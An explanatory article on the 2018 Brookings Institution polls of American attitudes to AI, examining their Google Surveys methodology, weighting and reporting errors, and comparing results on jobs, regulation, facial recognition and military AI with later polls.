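# The Brookings Institution's 2018 surveys of American attitudes to artificial intelligence, led by Darrell West

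## What were the Brookings AI surveys, and how were they carried out?

The Brookings Institution, a public policy think tank in Washington, ran five short online polls on artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies, one a month from May to September 2018. Darrell M. West oversaw all five. He was vice president of Governance Studies at Brookings and director of its Center for Technology Innovation, and had written a book on similar themes, *The Future of Work: Robots, AI, and Automation*. Brookings published the results of each poll as a web post, with the full questions and answers at the end.

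| Subject | Dates in 2018 | Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 9–11 May | 1,535 | 10 |
| Robots | 4–6 June | 2,021 | 10 |
| Self-driving cars | 8–10 July | 2,066 | 10 |
| AI in war, and company ethics | 19–21 August | 2,000 | 10 |
| Facial recognition | 23–27 September | 2,000 | 9 |

West later published polls about fake news in the 2018 elections, online shopping and, in July 2019, manufacturing. All of these belong to a series that Brookings' *Public Opinion Surveys on AI and Emerging Technologies* page describes as covering Americans' attitudes, though strictly the results apply only to adult internet users. About 89% of Americans were online in 2018, and the rest tended to be older, poorer, less educated and more rural.

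Brookings ran the polls on Google Surveys, an online polling platform that Google let it use for free. Google's list price for such surveys ran from 10 cents to $3 per completed response, so the five polls together would have cost at most about $29,000. The donation was awkward because several questions concerned the regulation and ethics of an industry in which Google is a leading company. Brookings stated that the questions and findings were the researchers' own. Google staff did check every survey on the platform against the company's policies before it ran, but no published evidence shows that they changed anything in West's.

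### How Google Surveys found its respondents

Google launched the platform in 2012 as Google Consumer Surveys. It worked mainly through news websites, which blocked part of an article until the reader answered a survey. In a June methods paper, Google (2018) reported that the network included more than 1,500 sites and that 74% of completed responses came from news sites. Researchers paid Google, which paid the publishers. A second pool of respondents consisted of Android users who had installed an app and earned store credit for answering. Brookings did not say which pool it used, but the websites are more likely because Google's menu offered them as the "general population" option.

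Google guessed website readers' age and sex from the sites they had visited, rather than asking them, and took their location from their computer's internet address. It acknowledged on its *Inferred demographics* help page that the guesses could be wrong when a household shared a computer. When Pew Research Center (2012) asked people directly, it found that Google had inferred the right gender for 75% of respondents and the right age bracket for about 44%. In *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys* (2016), the Rice University political scientists Santoso, Stein and Stevenson found that Google was right for 75–80% of respondents on gender and about half on age. Google could make no guess for roughly a quarter of their respondents, and it excluded such people from its weighted results.

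When a Brookings post compares men with women, it very probably compares people Google classified as men with people Google classified as women. Google let researchers add their own questions about age and sex, but the published Brookings questionnaires contain none. Misclassification usually makes differences between groups look smaller, so the real gaps may have been somewhat wider than the published ones.

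To get a balanced sample, Google set a target for each combination of age, gender and state, using Census Bureau estimates of the internet population, and showed fewer surveys to groups that had met their targets. This method works only if enough people respond. Google reported a response rate of 25% on the websites, counting anyone who answered at least the first question. Santoso and colleagues counted only people who finished, and got a rate of 6.4% for a ten-question survey, the length Brookings used. Brookings published no response rate.

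They also found that 25–42% of those who did answer chose "don't know", against about 8% in typical web surveys. A person who wants to get to an article has a good reason to click whatever is quickest. In its May poll, Brookings listed between 27% and 53% of responses to each question as "don't know or no answer". Those figures probably reflect in part how little the public had thought about AI in 2018, but some of those responses are likely due to impatience, and the published numbers give no way to separate the two.

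Google closed the platform on 1 November 2022 and stopped offering downloads of old results. The Brookings posts give only percentages, so anyone who wanted to reanalyse individual responses would need a copy that Brookings had kept.

### Brookings' case for the platform's accuracy

Below each poll, Brookings printed nearly the same paragraph defending Google Surveys. The paragraph relies on an election ranking, a comparison by Pew and an academic article. All three are real, but each supports less than Brookings implies.

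The ranking came from Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who compared pollsters after the 2012 presidential race. Techdirt's *Maybe Internet Polls Aren't So Bad After All* (2012) quotes his figures, which show that Google's last poll had Barack Obama ahead by 2.3 percentage points, while his lead in the votes counted by then was 2.6. According to Santoso and colleagues, Silver compared 23 organisations, and Google had the second-lowest average error. Research Live's *What does Google's election success mean for polling?* says the comparison included only pollsters with five or more polls in the final weeks. So Brookings reported the ranking correctly. But in 2012 Google allowed only one or two questions per person, and by November of an election year most people know how they will vote. The ranking therefore doesn't establish whether the same method can measure half-formed opinions about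 robots over ten questions in a row.

For its comparison, Pew put the same or similar questions to its own telephone samples and to Google's respondents between May and October 2012. Brookings gives the number of questions as 43, but Pew's document of 7 November 2012 gives it as 48. The median difference was three points, as Brookings reported. Brookings left out the mean, which was six points because a handful of questions differed by 10 to 21. For example, 63% of telephone respondents approved of President Obama's policy of letting people brought to the country illegally as children stay and work, compared with 52% on Google. The telephone results were not always more accurate. In Pew's poll, 34% of internet users said they had contacted a public official in the past year, compared with 18% on Google, and a Census Bureau survey of the general public had found 10%.

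Pew was more cautious than Google about what its work had shown. Greenbook's *Pew Research Discusses Their Experiments With Google Consumer Surveys* reports a conference talk by Scott Keeter, Pew's director of survey research, who described the work as a partnership with Google rather than a blind test. He added that Pew would keep using probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for all its major work. Two of the three arguments in the Brookings paragraph had already appeared in Google's 2016 leaflet, *Research that's fast and accurate, at the same time*, which cited Silver's ranking and Pew's work as proof of accuracy.

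The academic article is the Rice study, which appeared in the journal *Political Analysis*. Brookings quoted its conclusion that the platform was likely to be useful for "survey experimentalists", who show different wordings to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. If the sample in such an experiment has too many graduates, so does each group, and much of the error cancels out. The error doesn't cancel out in a poll that reports what percentage of the public holds a view. The Brookings polls were of this second kind; the posts give one wording per question and mention no random split.

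The platform had a weakness even for experiments. Santoso and colleagues repeated a well-known test in which more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". The gap was 24 points in their ten-question Google survey, compared with 35–40 in face-to-face interviews, and about a quarter of respondents could not afterwards identify the question's topic. They also found no reason to think Google's adjusted samples were more or less representative than other online samples of the same type.

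The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from a test that Google ran in early August 2018, the same month as the Brookings poll on war, and that Sostek (2019) reported in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys*. Sostek, a Google software engineer, put 21 questions to samples of about 3,000 people, on topics such as health insurance, tablet use and voting, for which benchmark figures exist. After Google's standard weighting, the answers missed the benchmarks by an average of about 8.7 points. Online panels that Pew had tested on the same questions had a similar average error of 8.3 points. Opinions about AI have no benchmark, so nobody can check the Brookings results this way, but the test gives a fair idea of how large their errors might be.

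### Weighting and margins of error

Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less, so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Google weighted by gender, age and region. In the August poll, for example, men were 55.9% of the sample but 47.9% of the target population, so each man should count as 47.9 ÷ 55.9, or about 0.86 of a person, and each woman as 52.1 ÷ 44.1, or about 1.18.

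Take the adversary question, which asked whether AI should be developed for warfare if adversaries are already developing it. Brookings reported that 51% of men and 39% of women said yes. With the sample's mix of men and women, the overall result is

0.559 × 51 + 0.441 × 39 ≈ 45.7%.

With the target's mix it is

0.479 × 51 + 0.521 × 39 ≈ 44.7%.

The published topline, the percentage of all respondents who gave a particular answer, is 45%. Google then made the same correction for age and region. Each correction slightly disturbed the earlier ones, so the software repeated the corrections for all three traits ten times, until all of them were close to their targets.

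The correction for gender moved the result by only about one point because the shift equals the error in the sample's make-up (8 points too many men) multiplied by the difference in opinion between men and women (12 points). Some imbalances were larger. In August, people aged 18 to 24 were 6.9% of the sample and 13.9% of the target, so each had to count roughly double. In the June poll on robots, 29.6% of Brookings' respondents were from the Northeast, compared with 18.0% of the target.

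Weighting can correct a sample only for the traits it uses, and education was not among them. That could have affected the results, because support for AI varied with education in another survey that summer. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the polling firm YouGov to survey 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June 2018, starting on the day the Brookings robots poll closed. They worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. After reading a short definition of AI and examples of its uses, 57% of college graduates supported developing it, compared with 29% of people with a high school education or less. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for income, gender and other traits.

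Sostek found that Google's sample over-represented people with college and postgraduate degrees by 11 to 17 points and White people by 10, and under-represented Black people by 8. If a sample had 11 points too many graduates and 11 too few people who stopped at high school, that alone would raise support for AI on the Oxford question by about three points (0.11 × 28), three times the effect of the gender correction above. If West's respondents resembled Sostek's, the Brookings figures probably slightly overstate the public's enthusiasm for AI.

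Adding education to the weights would not have removed all the error, however. In Sostek's experiment, weighting by the usual three traits reduced the average error by 3%. Weighting by those three plus education and race reduced it by 5%, but the error rose on some topics.

The Oxford survey had a more thorough design. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 who matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education, then weighted by region and 2016 presidential vote as well. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and published their data and code. Like Google's, however, their sample was drawn online without random selection.

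Brookings did not publish margins of error, the range within which a result would usually vary through random sampling alone. The simple formula for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. This gives about 2.5 points for the 1,535 people in May and 2.2 points for a sample of 2,000. The margin is much larger for smaller groups, such as the roughly 138 people aged 18 to 24 in the August sample, for whom it is about 8 points. In the same poll, 64% of men and 60% of women wanted human values to guide AI, a gap that chance alone could produce.

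These figures understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes random selection from the whole population. Google's respondents were people who happened to visit certain websites and were willing to answer. Pew concluded in 2012 that "no meaningful margin of error can be calculated" for such a sample, and Google called its margin "modeled" to mark the difference. The formula also doesn't account for wrongly guessed ages or careless clicking. The sample size is uncertain too, because Brookings did not say whether it counted its 2,000 respondents before or after removing people of unknown age, gender or region. Sostek aimed for 1,500 completed responses per survey and had about 1,100 left after that step. If Brookings counted before it, a similar loss would leave about 1,500 people in the weighted results. An average miss of 8.7 points is about four times the simple margin, and a larger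 sample of the same sort of people would not reduce it much.

### The published record and its errors

The Brookings write-ups are short web posts, but each gives the wording of every question, the overall result for every answer, and the make-up of the sample beside that of the target population. This is enough detail for a reader to catch several mistakes in them.

The largest error is in the text of the June post on robots, which gives 61% of people as unworried, 29% as worried and 22% as unsure, a total of 112%. The toplines list 8% as somewhat worried and 9% as very worried, so the correct figure for worried is 17%. In August the error is in the toplines, which give a don't-know share of 2% on whether AI should be developed for warfare, so the answers add up to only 70%. The text gives 32%, which is plainly right.

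In its post on the July poll about self-driving cars, Brookings printed "definitely no" twice among the answers on test rides. The second, at 16%, must be "definitely yes", since Brookings put the total in favour at 30%. Brookings also wrote in the post that human error, distraction or intoxication plays a part in 90% of highway *fatalities*, but the survey question said that 90% of *accidents* involve human error.

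Other mismatches are only one percentage point and probably come from rounding. The August text puts opposition to developing AI for warfare at 39%, but the topline figures add up to 38%. In September, Brookings reported that 38% had an unfavourable view of facial recognition in schools, but the topline figures add up to 37%.

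## What did respondents say about jobs, privacy and regulation?

In Brookings's May 2018 poll on AI in general, respondents were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs and privacy than to increase them. They were also more likely to expect AI to make life easier than harder. At least a third gave no view on each question.

| Subject | Answers | Don't know | Among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
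| Jobs | 38% reduce, 13% no effect, 12% create | 37% | 60% reduce |
| Personal privacy | 49% reduce, 12% no effect, 5% increase | 34% | 74% reduce |
| Day-to-day life | 34% easier, 13% harder | 53% | 72% easier |
| Threat to human beings | 32% yes, 24% no | 44% | 57% yes |
| Government regulation | 42% for, 17% against | 41% | 71% for |

The right-hand column leaves out the don't-knows. On jobs, 38% of all respondents expected losses, which is about 60% of the 63% who gave a view. The 60% applies to everyone only if the other 37% would have split the same way when pressed, which nobody tested. Depending on how they would have answered, the share expecting losses could be anywhere from 38% to 75%. For the threat question, the range is 32% to 76%.

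Some respondents probably answered "don't know" because of the choices they were given. The jobs and privacy questions included "no effect", but the question on day-to-day life offered only "easier" and "harder". "Don't know" was the only answer left for anyone who expected no change, which may be why that question has the highest don't-know share in the poll.

Brookings also asked about general feelings toward AI, and 41% of respondents were very or somewhat positive and 41% were very or somewhat optimistic. Thirty-nine percent were very or somewhat worried, 34% were "not very worried" and 27% did not know. The scales stopped at "not very", so respondents who strongly disliked AI could choose nothing more negative than "not very positive".

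Men were more likely than women to expect job losses (42% to 34%), less privacy (54% to 44%) and an easier life (41% to 28%). They were also more likely to call AI a threat (35% to 28%) and to want the government to regulate it (48% to 37%). In a sample of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. The simplest explanation for men being both more hopeful and more fearful is that fewer of them chose "don't know". That can't fully explain the pattern, though, because Zhang and Dafoe's Oxford survey that June also found men more supportive of developing AI, by 47% to 35%.

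The age differences are weaker evidence. People aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to expect job losses, at 43%, but only about 230 people in that age group responded, which gives a margin of error of more than 6 points. People under 35 were the most likely to expect AI to make life easier, and those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to see it as a threat.

### Comparing the jobs result with later polls

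When Pew Research Center asked a similar question, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in August 2024, and 71% did in June 2026 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Too much changed between the earlier 38% and these two figures to treat all three as a trend.

Brookings began its question with "Do you expect artificial intelligence to" and followed it with the three answers about jobs. It did not specify a country or period. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the United States over the next 20 years, which gives AI a long time to have an effect. Its survey also covers all adults, including those who are not online, and draws on a standing panel whose members have agreed to take surveys. Brookings surveyed only internet users, probably recruited on websites.

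The don't-know shares also differ greatly. The Brookings poll had 37% don't-knows, while only 16% chose Pew's visible "Not sure" answer in 2024 and 14% in 2026. People may have formed opinions by then, but the Brookings method seems to have produced a good part of its don't-knows. In June 2018, a month after the Brookings poll, only about 10% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents said they did not know whether they supported developing AI, although they had just read a definition of AI and 28% chose a neutral answer that Brookings did not offer.

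Leaving out the don't-knows everywhere gives 60% for Brookings in 2018 and, for Pew, 77% in 2024 and 83% in 2026. The gap between 2018 and 2024 falls from 26 points to 17. Pollsters working in the same year can differ by nearly that much:

- In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected a decrease in the number of jobs.
- In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities.
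- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share expecting job losses over the next ten years at 79%.

Pollsters who repeated their own questions provide better evidence of growing pessimism. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and Gallup's rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

The threat question is also hard to compare with later polling. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Brookings survey, 32% agreed that AI "represents" a threat to human beings, which is a firmer belief, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely.

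### Robots and self-driving cars

In June, 61% of respondents told Brookings that they were uncomfortable with robots, and 61% said they were unworried about them. At least 22% of the sample must have given both answers, perhaps because they disliked the idea of a robot in the house but didn't expect to meet one soon. When asked about particular uses, 68% were uninterested in a robot that cleans, 67% in one that provides home security, and 84% in one that helps care for a child or an aging relative. A majority, 52%, thought it likely that within 30 years robots could do most of what humans do now.

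The order of the answers may partly explain these results. In six of the ten June questions, the answer printed first was also the most popular. "Very uncomfortable" came first on one scale and "very unworried" on the other, so hurried respondents clicking the top answer would have raised both figures. Brookings did not say whether the order on screen varied, although it noted a random or rotated order for three questions in other months. Careless clicking can't explain everything, because the last opinion listed was the most popular on some questions in later polls.

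The question about how much respondents would pay for a robot that does chores had no $0 option. 42% chose the lowest range, "$1 to $250", and 39% gave no figure. People who would pay nothing had to either choose the lowest range or give no figure.

In July, Brookings found that 21% of respondents said they were likely to ride in a self-driving car and 61% said they were unlikely to. The likely share was 28% among men and 17% among women. A 10% insurance discount raised the overall figure to 29%. Brookings contrasted its result with a Pew poll from May 2017, in which 44% said they would ride in one, and noted that Pew's figures excluded don't-knows. Excluding them from the Brookings figures gives 21 ÷ 82, or 26%, which narrows the 23-point gap by only 5 points. The rest of the gap could come from differences in wording or method, or from recent deaths involving self-driving vehicles, which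 Brookings suggested were making people nervous.

Brookings also told respondents that about 40,000 Americans die in highway accidents each year, then asked whether self-driving cars would reduce accidents. Only 23% said yes. When a second question mentioned that 90% of accidents involve human error, 27% said yes. Brookings concluded that favourable facts do not change many people's minds. But both questions included a fact, so the poll has no baseline for measuring how much the facts changed anyone's opinion.

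### Four questions about regulation

Brookings asked about regulation in four of the five polls, each time about a different subject.

| Subject | What Brookings asked | Answers | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (May) | Whether officials should regulate it | 42% yes, 17% no | 41% |
| Robots (June) | Whether to set up a Federal Robotics Commission | 32% yes, 29% no | 39% |
| Self-driving cars (July) | How much the government should regulate them | 54% very much, 26% somewhat, 9% not very much | 11% |
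| Facial recognition (September) | How much the government should regulate it | 35% very much, 34% somewhat, 11% not very much | 20% |

Adding the top two answers gives 80% for at least some regulation of self-driving cars and 69% for facial recognition, far more than for AI or robots. Perhaps people wanted rules for products they could picture and had less to say about AI in the abstract, but Brookings also changed the format of the questions. Respondents could answer no to the May and June questions on AI and robots. In the later two, Brookings asked how much to regulate and did not offer "not at all", so opponents of any regulation had to choose "not very much" or "don't know".

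The don't-know shares suggest that the format mattered. In July, 11% answered "don't know" to the regulation question, compared with between 18% and 26% for the other nine questions. In September the regulation question again had the lowest share in the poll, at 20%. These were the same people answering about the same subject, so familiarity with cars or cameras can't explain the difference. The order of the answers may also have contributed, since "very much" came first in July and last in September, if the published lists match what respondents saw.

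Support was 42% for regulating AI in May but 32% for a robotics commission in June, and an experiment in the Oxford survey helps explain the drop. Zhang and Dafoe showed each person one of three statements, chosen at random, saying that AI, robots, or both require careful management. Agreement was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both (*Appendix B*, which contains the questionnaire), differences small enough to be chance. Since the wording mattered so little, the June result probably reflects doubts about a new federal agency. Men's answers fit that reading, because they were more supportive than women of regulating AI in May, but in June Brookings listed them among the groups least supportive of the commission.

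The overall figure in the Oxford experiment, 82%, is about twice Brookings' 42%, but it measures support for a much weaker proposal. "Management" could mean a company checking its own products, and hardly anyone favours careless management. The question also encourages acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a proposal when no drawback or alternative is mentioned.

Gallup dealt with that problem in 2025 by offering a choice. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 79% among both Republicans and independents and 88% among Democrats. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and many people may not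 notice slower AI development. Still, an answer given with a stated trade-off is stronger evidence than one given without it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Brookings offered no such trade-off in its regulation questions, so nobody knows how many of its 42% would have accepted one in 2018.

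### Who should decide

In August, Brookings asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Half of respondents did not know, 19% chose the general public, 11% private company leaders, 9% legislators, 7% software coders and 4% judges.

Zhang and Dafoe cited this result as a sign that Americans want AI regulated but are unsure who the regulators should be. The question doesn't fully support that reading, since a person might want legislators to set limits on AI and still leave its design to engineers. Brookings also let respondents choose only one answer from a short list that included no regulatory agency, university or independent expert.

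The Oxford survey asked people to rate institutions one at a time, and far fewer answered "don't know" than in the Brookings survey. The share was between 11% and 15% for most of the institutions in *Appendix B*. About 42% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 38% for non-governmental scientific organisations, 27% for the federal government and 21% for Facebook. On a separate question about developing AI, confidence was highest in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). The Brookings figure for legislators therefore fits a wider distrust of government, but the 50% who answered "don't know" probably overstates how many people had no preference.

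Many people want the government to do more to regulate AI, even though they doubt it can do so effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In another national poll, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Gallup also asked about independent experts, whom Brookings left off its list. Vigers and Lall reported that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves.

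### Facial recognition and the effect of wording

In September, Brookings asked about facial recognition in four places. More respondents were unfavourable than favourable towards its use in shops (50% to 27%), airports (44% to 31%) and stadiums (44% to 33%). For schools, 41% were favourable and 37% unfavourable, though the post's text gives only the unfavourable figure. Each of these questions mentioned a purpose, such as protecting students or preventing theft, which probably made the answers more favourable. When Brookings mentioned no benefit, 42% said the software invaded their privacy and 28% said it did not. Asked about a government database of faces, 49% opposed it and 22% supported it.

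Brookings then asked, "Do you think there should be limits on the use of facial recognition software ..." Half of respondents said yes, 26% said no and 24% did not know.

Less than three months later, the Center for Data Innovation got what looks like the opposite result. The centre is a research institute affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that gets much of its funding from industry, according to Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*. It polled 3,151 adult internet users from 13 to 16 December 2018, also using Google Surveys with Google's donated help. Castro's *Survey*, the centre's write-up, reports that 26% agreed with the statement "The government should strictly limit the use of facial recognition technology", 45% disagreed and 29% did neither.

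The platform, weighting and population were nearly the same in both polls, so the wording most likely explains the difference. Brookings's "limits" could include something as mild as requiring a warrant, but the centre's "strictly limit" sounds close to a ban, and FedScoop noted that the centre did not explore what "strict" meant to respondents. Brookings asked only about the police, while the centre asked about every use. The centre also offered "neither agree nor disagree", which people with mild views could choose. Any of these differences could have lowered the centre's figure, but it isn't possible to tell from the two polls which did.

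The centre then repeated its statement, each time adding a drawback of strict limits. When the limits meant that shops could not use the technology against shoplifting, 24% agreed. When they meant that airports could not use it to speed up security lines, 20% did. With the words "even if it comes at the expense of public safety", agreement fell to 18% and disagreement rose to 55%. The versions are useful because the rest of the statement stayed the same, but they mentioned only the drawbacks of regulating. The centre did not ask whether people would accept the technology even if it led to wrongful arrests, which might well have moved opinion the other way. Answers to its accuracy questions suggest this, because 59% would let police use software that was always correct, but only 39% would if it was correct 80% of the time.

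Morning Consult, a third pollster, asked 2,201 adults directly about police use of facial recognition software in late August. Nearly two-thirds supported it (Sabin, 2018, *64% of Adults OK With Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Software*). This is compatible with the 50% in Brookings' survey who favored limits, since many people presumably wanted the police to have the software and to follow rules when using it.

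Daniel Castro, the centre's director, drew a stronger conclusion. In ITIF's *National Survey Finds Few Americans Want Strict Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), he said people seemed to have "warmed up to facial recognition technology quite quickly". But a single poll can't show a change in attitudes, and the question in the closest earlier poll, by Brookings, was too different to compare.

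## What did respondents say about AI in war and competition with other countries?

In August 2018, Brookings asked, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" More respondents opposed this than supported it. When Brookings repeated the question and added "if we know adversaries already are developing them", supporters outnumbered opponents.

| Answer | AI for warfare | If adversaries are developing it |
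|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 18% | 29% |
| Possibly yes | 12% | 16% |
| Possibly no | 11% | 9% |
| Definitely no | 27% | 16% |
| Don't know | 32% | 30% |

Support rose from 30% to 45%, while opposition fell from 38% (39% in Brookings' text) to 25%. The don't-know share fell by only two points, so most of the new support probably came from people who had first said no rather than from the undecided. Among respondents who gave a view, support rose from 44% to 64%.

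Support on the adversary question varied by age and region as well as by gender. People over 65 were more likely to say yes (53%) than those aged 18 to 34, for whom Brookings' text gives no figure. Support ranged from 41% in the West to 51% in the Northeast, but only about 276 respondents lived in the Northeast. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between those two regions, so the regional gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than the 12-point gap between men and women.

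### What the 15-point rise can show

The same people answered both questions, so much of the error from an unbalanced sample cancels out, and the rise is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

However, Brookings asked the adversary question second, and reported no group that saw only one of the two questions. Some people who get nearly the same question twice may guess that the added fact is supposed to matter and change their answer, which would exaggerate the rise. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would shrink it. Brookings could have checked for these effects by asking a random half of the sample only the adversary question.

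The wording was also vague. Brookings described the result as support for the United States developing "such weapons", but neither question mentioned weapons or the United States. "Warfare" could cover anything from planning supply deliveries to using autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Brookings also didn't name the adversaries, and Americans differ about who they are. In a November 2026 survey for the Reagan Institute, 36% named China as the greatest threat to the country, 21% Russia and 13% Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*.

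The rise may mean that support for military AI depends on what rivals do. Someone could dislike the technology and still not want to be the only side without it. The paper *Adopting AI* (2023) cites the Brookings figures in this way. The best evidence for this interpretation comes from *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a survey experiment on 2,500 Americans that used random assignment, which the Brookings surveys lacked. News that rivals were developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons. News that allies were developing them raised it too, which fear of an enemy can't easily explain. Perhaps some people find a weapon more acceptable once other countries are building it.

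The other reading is that Brookings gave respondents only a reason to say yes. Two political scientists had already argued over this problem. One of them, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, had run an experiment in which he told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), support was 61% when the weapons protected troops and were more effective, compared with 41% when they were offensive and no more effective.

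Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of autonomous weapons, when he could also have asked people to imagine the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that most people know little about the subject and form their views from what politicians and campaigners tell them. He said that testing those arguments shows how a real debate might move opinion. They agreed that when people heard no argument, more opposed the weapons than supported them (48% to 38% in Horowitz's data).

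By Carpenter's standard, the 30% better measures what Brookings' respondents thought about military AI, while the 45% measures how they reacted to one common argument for it. Other arguments can have a similar effect. Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey* reports that in the 2025 survey, 27% called greater use of AI in US military systems a good idea, and 38% did after hearing that experts thought it could give the country a strategic advantage.

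### Later versions of the adversary question

Gallup got a very similar result seven years later, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit focused on US technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed such weapons first, 53% would support US development and 32% would oppose it. Strong support was 13 points higher in that case, at 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

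Among people with a view, support rose from 45% to 62% in Gallup's survey and from 44% to 64% in Brookings'. The match is surprising because Gallup asked about autonomous weapons, a much narrower and more controversial technology. Perhaps many of Brookings' respondents also pictured such weapons when they read "warfare", or opinion had shifted between the surveys and the match is a coincidence.

Gallup had a better sample than Brookings. It surveyed 3,128 adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025 through a standing panel recruited at random, while Brookings polled whoever came across a Google survey online. Gallup also specified that the United States would develop the weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. As in the Brookings poll, men and older people were more supportive. But Gallup's question also gave respondents a reason to say yes and none to say no, so the survey makes the size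 of the rise in support more credible but doesn't show what caused it. The condition may have mostly reminded respondents of a threat they already saw, since 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

In February 2026, Morning Consult asked a version of the question that gave a reason for each side, in a survey of 1,976 adults for the think tank ITIF. Respondents could say that the United States must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, or that it should ban them as too dangerous and unethical. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives the result only for Republicans, who chose development by 48% to 34%. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to support deploying such weapons (35% to 16%), so support for development among all adults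 was probably lower. That suggests the adversary argument is less persuasive alongside an opposing one, though a ban is a stronger alternative than simply saying no.

When pollsters give only the argument in favour, agreement can be high. In April 2026, YouGov showed 1,120 citizens a statement from Palantir, a software company that sells to the military, that AI weapons will be built anyway and that adversaries will not pause to debate them. In YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026), 60% agreed, 12% disagreed and 29% were unsure. Some of this agreement probably reflects a tendency to agree with any statement, because more people agreed than disagreed with 20 of the 22 Palantir statements in the survey. A person can also agree that rivals will build such weapons without wanting the United States to do so.

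### An experiment with arguments about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe had tested arguments on both sides in their Oxford survey, two months before Brookings asked about war. They first told all respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. One group went straight to the questions. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
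- An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Each statement mentioned a drawback, which neither Brookings question did.

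On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, reports a correlation of only −0.05 between the two answers, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. Brookings did not ask about cooperation, and its 45% may well include many people who would also have welcomed an agreement with the adversary. DiGiuseppe and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

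Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China changed little, perhaps because all respondents had already read about the arms race. The Hawking article also warned of war but changed little, so the Musk result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it heavily. Still, it suggests that an argument against military AI can lower support, and Brookings did not test one.

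### Which military uses people object to

People object most to weapons that kill without human control. In December 2018, four months after the Brookings poll, Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 61% opposed such weapons and 22% favoured them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, paid for the Ipsos poll.

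*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compared this use with five others. The researchers chose three uses that involve lethal force and three that do not, and varied how much the AI does by itself within each set. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Ipsos removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

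| Use of AI | Lethal force | Average US rating |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.22 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.99 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.85 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | 4.83 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.31 |

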